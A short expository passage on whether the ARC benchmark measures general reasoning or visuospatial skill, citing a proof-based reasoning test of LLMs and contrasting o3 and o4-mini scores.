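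Fluid intelligence doesn't have to involve spatial reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests it with abstract logic problems. A model has to write, check or repair a proof, and a program verifies every step. o4-mini slightly outscored o3 on a well-known mathematics contest, but on one of the proof-writing tasks it got 6% and o3 got 22%. Models of the same generation should rank in much the same order on ARC as on these proofs if ARC measures reasoning in general, but the order should often differ if ARC mainly measures visuospatial skill.
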